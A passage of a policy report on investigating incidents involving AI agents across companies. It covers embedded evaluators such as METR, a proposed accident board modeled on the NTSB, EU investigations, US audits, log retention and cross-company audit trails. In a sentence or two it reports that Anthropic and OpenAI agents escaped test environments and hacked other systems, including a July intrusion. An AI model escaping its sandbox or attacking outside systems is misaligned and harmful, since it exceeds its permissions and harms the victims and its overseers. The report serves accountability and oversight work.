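People who work inside a company can find evidence that no log format was designed to record, such as staff messages about an alert. METR investigated the July intrusion within limits that OpenAI set. Both OpenAI and Anthropic have since made standing arrangements.

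In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that it had given six METR employees access like that of its own staff. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) describes agreements with METR, Transluce, Apollo Research and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

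Even narrow redactions can remove the most important evidence. In November METR published an assessment of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic argued that the evidence could help other developers move faster. That may well be a good reason, but readers have to trust METR's judgment about evidence they cannot see. A company in a dispute with Anthropic would probably not accept a finding on that basis.

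Anthropic compares its METR evaluators to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks, but the comparison is only partly right. The law gives bank examiners their powers, and a bank can't send them away, whereas METR has access only because Anthropic agrees to it. METR also has more freedom to publish, because US bank examiners' findings are normally confidential.

The main limit on investigating an incident between companies is that each company can open only its own records. METR now works inside both Anthropic and OpenAI, but neither can give it access to a victim's servers.

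### An accident board

An accident board could investigate all the companies at once. In 2016 the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman proposed a National Algorithms Safety Board, modeled partly on the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates plane crashes.

The NTSB chooses the scope of its investigations, can subpoena records, and publishes its own findings. Airlines and manufacturers contribute engineers because the board needs their knowledge, but their lawyers and insurers are excluded. The board determines the probable cause of an accident, not legal liability, and the law bars its reports from lawsuits for damages, which makes it easier for companies to cooperate. A party in Birch's position would still have to prove its case in court from the underlying records.

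RAND, a research organization, warned in a 2000 study that companies taking part in NTSB investigations have a conflict of interest because they expect to be sued. A similar board for AI would probably have the same problem, since few outsiders would understand a developer's systems well enough to investigate without the developer's help.

The US tried something similar for computer security with the Cyber Safety Review Board, set up in 2021. The board examined how hackers linked to China had read US officials' email on Microsoft's servers in 2023. The State Department had noticed the intrusion in detailed logs that it paid extra for. Microsoft never established how the hackers had obtained one of its signing keys, and it no longer had logs that might have shown this. The board had no subpoena power and relied on Microsoft's cooperation. In January 2025 the government dismissed the board's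 members. A board for AI would be stronger if a law established it, as with the NTSB, and if companies had to keep the logs it would need. Most agents are not required to have any equivalent of the flight recorders that aircraft must carry.

The table compares the powers in each arrangement.

| Arrangement | Scope | Redaction | Publication | Companies covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Central repository | Regulator decides | Regulator decides, within privacy law | Regulator | All that must report |
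| Published tree heads, entries under legal process | Court decides | Court decides after hearing objections | Partly public, through the court | Any within the court's reach |
| METR at Anthropic | Access like that of staff | Anthropic can require narrow redactions | METR | Anthropic |
| OpenAI's assessors | Agreed with OpenAI | OpenAI can redact confidential information | Each assessor, possibly after a delay | OpenAI |
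| Accident board | Board decides | Board decides, within the law | Board | All that the law covers |

An accident board would have been the best choice for the July intrusion, which involved several companies and raised questions of public safety. It would not have time for ordinary disputes, such as one over an invoice. For those, published tree heads are probably the most realistic option, because companies can start publishing them without waiting for a regulator. A repository makes the most sense in an industry such as payments, which already has a regulator and a standard format.

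### Official investigations and audits

On December 4, 2026, Reuters reported, citing Bloomberg, that the European Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI, possibly that month. Both companies had disclosed that their agents got out of test environments and hacked other systems. Since August, the Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale, and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

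These would be among the first cases in which a public authority could demand records about such an incident rather than rely on what a company chose to share. But some lawyers argue that the AI Act's research exemption covers the tests. If they are right, the Commission could lack authority over the July intrusion, because most of the activity came from an unreleased research model. Also, the Commission can demand information about general-purpose models only from their providers, so it might need the victims' cooperation to get the other half of the evidence.

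In the US, six companies have agreed to hire outside auditors by December 31, 2026, as Reuters reports in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026). They are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. The deadline follows from a voluntary accord they signed with the White House in September. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by January 31, 2027. These audits could show, before anything goes wrong, whether a company keeps usable logs. But each company will hire its own auditor, so the accord doesn't make anyone responsible for comparing one company's records with another's.

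### Objections to handing over records

Companies object that logs reveal trade secrets. Sardianos and colleagues reply that inclusion proofs let a company prove that its log is authentic without publishing the model that produced it. They acknowledge that this is only a partial answer. The disputed entries may themselves contain prices or a secret system prompt. Courts often let only the other side's lawyers and independent experts see such material. Their access would be enough to establish when Cedar received the hold.

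Legal privilege is harder to get around. After a breach, companies often have their lawyers hire the investigators, so that the findings count as legal advice or preparation for a lawsuit. *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods, 2023) found that lawyers often tell investigators not to put recommendations in writing, or not to write a report at all. This can leave even the company with a poor record of what happened. But privilege covers communications with lawyers, not the facts, and a log that software made in the normal course of business is usually not privileged. Companies could therefore exchange logs and keep their lawyers' analysis to themselves.

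The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) forbids companies from keeping personal data in their records for longer than its purpose requires. The AI Act's six-month minimum retention period does not apply where data protection law provides otherwise, but datenschutz notizen's *AI logging under the EU AI Act* treats it as a "legal baseline" for companies' retention schedules. Six months may be too short, since intruders can go unnoticed for that long and lawsuits take years.

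HANSARD proposes deleting the contents on schedule but keeping the tree heads for years. If Cedar has deleted an entry, Birch can still prove that its copy is genuine, as long as someone kept the inclusion proof. Hashes can leak personal data, though, because anyone can hash every possible phone number and look for a match. Companies can prevent this by adding a random value to each entry before hashing it, and deleting that value along with the entry.

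A court may also order a company to keep data it would otherwise delete. In May 2025 a US judge hearing the *New York Times*'s copyright case against OpenAI ordered the company to preserve ChatGPT conversations, including ones that users had deleted. OpenAI objected that this violated its users' privacy, and the order ended in September. An order limited to the few agents involved in an incident would affect the privacy of far fewer people.

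Records may be in another country. Since August 2026, authorities in one EU country investigating a crime have been able to order communications and cloud companies in another to hand over data, normally within ten days. The US CLOUD Act of 2018 lets American authorities demand data that US providers store abroad. Neither law helps a private company with a civil claim. Birch would do better with a contract that names a court and requires both sides to preserve their logs. Such a contract works only between companies that know each other, so it would not have helped Hugging Face against an unknown attacker.

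Small operators worry about cost. Storing basic records is a minor part of it, since a million *Agent Flight Recorder* records take up about half a gigabyte. Full transcripts are much larger, but staff, audits and lawyers cost far more than storing either. EU lawmakers have faced the same objection to other parts of the AI Act, and the Commission proposed extending simpler documentation rules to about 8,250 more companies in the Digital Omnibus. Logging rules for agents could similarly apply only above a certain payment size, or let a small company rely on records kept by its bank or platform.

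### Who keeps the records coherent

Someone has to make sure that the companies' records can be joined. In the Singapore Consensus, a report with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, Bengio and colleagues write that when several agents work together, keeping their audit trails coherent across organizations "falls to whoever operates the orchestration layer". This layer is the software that gives the agents their tasks and passes work between them.

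That is sensible when such a party exists. A marketplace can refuse agents that don't keep proper records, and card networks could play the same role for payments. Reid and colleagues' study for the Australian government mentions Mastercard's Agent Pay, which started in Australia in January 2026. It lets the merchant and both banks tell that an agent made the purchase instead of the cardholder.

Nobody orchestrates the agents of Alder, Birch and Cedar. Alder's agent comes closest, because it instructs Cedar's, but it has no control over Birch's. Alder is also a party to the dispute and Cedar's customer, so Birch would have little reason to trust a record Alder assembled. In July, OpenAI ran the software behind all the attacking agents, but Hugging Face was not part of that system and had never agreed to its rules.

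Reid and colleagues allow for this by separating two situations. In the first, companies share an environment under agreed rules. Those rules can create what they call a federated audit infrastructure, in which each company keeps and signs its own segment of the log and a shared identity system connects the segments. The companies also agree in advance on how to report incidents and how to respond to them together.

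In the second, agents meet on the open internet and no shared rules bind them. No one there has the authority to issue identities, and companies that want to respond jointly to an incident have no forum for doing so and no legal protection if they do. Reid and colleagues suggest that a government-funded standards body may be the best candidate to issue identities, but add that none has taken on the job. They point to Let's Encrypt, which made website certificates nearly universal by issuing them automatically and for free. The study makes no policy recommendations, so it leaves open whether a government should require any of this.

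Companies can use contracts to move some of their dealings from the second situation into the first. Birch has no contract with Cedar, but it has one with Alder, so Birch could refuse to sell unless Alder uses a payment company that signs receipts for sellers' messages and publishes its tree heads. Alder is Cedar's customer, so it is in a much better position than Birch to insist on both.
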